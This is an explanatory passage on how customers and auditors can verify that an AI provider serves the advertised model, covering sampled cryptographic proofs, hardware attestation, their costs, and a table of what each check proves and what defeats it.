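1. The provider publishes a commitment to the full-precision version of its model.
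2. With every answer, it sends a commitment to the scores from which it chose each token.
3. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's, and asks for a proof only after receiving the answer.
4. The provider recomputes the answer at full precision, keeping the same tokens, and proves how far the committed scores lie from the recomputed ones.
5. The auditor flags the answer if too many tokens show a large distance.

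One measure of distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In the "yes" and "no" example, it is 0.2. When Guo and colleagues ran Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, the distance from the full-precision model was above 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens. This rose to 1.7% at 8 bits, and to 11% when they substituted the 8-billion-weight version.

The method rarely detects an 8-bit model from a single answer, because the threshold has to be strict enough to avoid flagging honest providers. In the main tests, it flagged between 1.3% and 10.3% of 8-bit answers, depending on the model and the task. The budget formula from IRIS applies here too. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check catches 1% of those, the auditor needs 3.00/0.001, or about 3,000 proofs, for a 95% chance of at least one detection.

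Guo and colleagues propose a more cautious rule that allows three flagged answers in 3,000 before the auditor accuses the provider. Assuming a pessimistic detection rate, they estimate at least a 30% chance per day of catching such a provider. At 30%, the provider would have a less than 3% chance of escaping detection through ten days of audits. They estimate that the chance of wrongly accusing an honest provider is tiny, but this estimate is an extrapolation because they saw no false alarms in the few thousand answers they tested.

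Recording and committing to the scores slowed the service by 0.3% to 1.0%. A proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, so the method is practical only if proofs are rare. At one proof per million requests, proofs that take 400 times as long add 0.04% to the computing time.

The prototype's proofs ran inside a TDX enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor, so the customer has to trust Intel, even though the paper presents the method as independent of trusted hardware. A purely mathematical proof would remove the need for that trust, but existing systems that produce such proofs for language models work only with whole-number arithmetic, which is inefficient on current GPUs.

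A commitment also ties the provider to one set of weights without showing that those weights belong to the advertised model. Anyone can check this for an open model by computing the code from the published file and comparing it with the provider's, but customers of a closed model have to trust the developer. The guarantee depends on the provider not recognising the auditor before answering, and on a dishonest provider cheating on at least a tenth of requests.

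### Signed statements from the chip

Hardware attestation lets a customer check which software a machine has loaded by relying on its chip instead of the provider's word. The manufacturer places a secret key in the chip. When the machine starts, the chip computes a short code from the software being loaded. The customer sends a fresh random number, and the chip uses its key to sign the number together with the code. The customer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the code with the one for the approved software. The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old signature.

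The signed code must cover the weights as well as the program, because an approved program could otherwise load a different model. The statement must also contain a key for an encrypted connection, or the provider could show the customer a statement from one machine and answer requests from another. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever approved the software. Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can forge its statements.

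Attestation can cover every request, including the 0.8% that a sampled audit would probably miss. Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of about 20% on NVIDIA's H100, and add that only certain NVIDIA GPUs support attestation. Providers that use Google's TPUs or other chips would need a costly redesign.

A chip that computes wrongly can still sign a correct statement, because the signing process doesn't check the chip's arithmetic. The defective GPUs in ByteDance's clusters showed normal status readings. Repeating the computation on another machine could reveal an error larger than the allowance for rounding.

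### What a passed check certifies

Correct weights at the stated precision do not prove that a model's ability is intact. The three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 did not alter the weights, and Patodiya's broken builds would have passed a file comparison. A failed check doesn't prove a loss either, since the DeepSeek routes' differences from the official one had little relation to their accuracy in science. The operator still has to run reference tasks to measure ability.

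| Check | What a pass supports | Whom the customer must trust | Main cost | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing distributions of answers | The answers resemble the reference on the tested prompts | The reference endpoint | Hundreds of requests | Recognising the prompts; harmless changes of settings cause false alarms |
| Recalled facts | No wholesale swap for a cheaper model | The reference endpoint | Under $1 per audit once the questions exist | Recognising the questions; compression and small substituted shares may pass |
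| Random strings | No known substitute above a chosen share of requests | The endpoints that supplied the examples | About 100 queries in a good case, thousands in a bad one | Recognising the requests; imitation; closely related models |
| Unusually surprising answers | Few answers come from another model | The auditor's copy of the weights | 200 requests and 2 to 8 minutes on a GPU | A very similar earlier release; compression may pass |
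| Recomputing samples | The sampled answers came from these weights and settings, within rounding | Whoever recomputes them | One pass through the model per sample | Knowing the samples in advance |
| Proofs on samples | Large-scale cheating against the committed model is unlikely | The auditor and, in the prototype, Intel | Up to 1% of throughput, plus slow proofs | Recognising the auditor; committing to the wrong model |
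| Hardware attestation | The chip loaded the approved software and weights | The chip's manufacturer and whoever approved the software | About 20% on an H100 | A stolen key; weights missing from the signed code; faulty arithmetic goes unnoticed |
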